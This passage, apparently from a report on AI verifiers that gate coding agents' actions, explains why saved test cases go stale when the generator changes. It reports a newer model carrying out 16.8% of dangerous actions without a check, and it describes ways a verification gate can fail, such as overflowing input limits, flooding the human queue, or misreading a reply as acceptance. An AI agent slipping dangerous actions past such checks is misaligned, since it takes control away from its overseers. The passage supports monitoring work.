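Saved cases are a fair test of a new verifier, but they came from the previous generator, so they can't show how well the old verifier will judge a new generator. A newer generator may attempt more dangerous actions. In the RAIL Guard experiment, GPT-5.3 carried out 16.8% of dangerous actions without a check, compared with 8.0% for GPT-5.2, even though GPT-5.3's written answers failed the product's checks less often. A stronger generator's mistakes may also be harder to spot, as they were in the mathematics experiments.

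A new generator can affect the outage path too. If it works longer before stopping, its conversations will exceed the verifier's input limit more often. If it sends more requests at once, it will fill the human queue sooner. A new verifier may format its replies differently or take longer to answer, so a gate that handled the old one correctly could hold everything or misread a reply as acceptance.

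Test results also become outdated quickly when only the software changes. Trajectory Labs tested version 2.1.205 of Claude Code in July, and *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) used version 2.1.322 as its baseline on 12 November. Apollo Research expects to repeat its tests whenever a developer releases a new version of a verifier, or when the models it supervises become riskier.

A team that buys its verifier may not know when the model has changed. Codex, for instance, requests its reviewer by a general label, which OpenAI could point at a different model. Running a fixed set of cases every night would help detect such a change. With 200 dangerous cases, a rise in the miss rate from 10% to 20% would produce about 40 misses instead of 20, enough to justify running the full tests again.
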